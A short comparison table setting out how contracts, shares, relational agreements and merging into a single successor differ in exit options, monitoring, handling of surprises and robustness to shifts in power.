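| Arrangement | Exit | Repeated monitoring | Response to surprises | Response to changes in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | When it expires, by mutual consent or by paying the penalty | Of every action it covers | Applies only to what its terms cover, so the parties may have to renegotiate | Holds while the enforcer can still punish the stronger side |
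| Shares | By selling them, unless the owner has promised not to | Of the accounts, and of secret sales or bets | Give owners a stake in anything that affects profits, but in nothing else | Gain value as the partner grows, but a partner beyond the law's reach can cancel them |
| Relational agreement | At any time, by giving up future cooperation | Of what each side does in every round | The parties can adapt if they agree on what is fair | Ends once one side gains more from a breach than it loses |
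| Merging | None | Of the successor once, before it takes control, though its parts may later drift | The successor applies its goal to every new situation, even if the goal is wrong | Shifts between the parents no longer matter, but outsiders can still overtake the successor |
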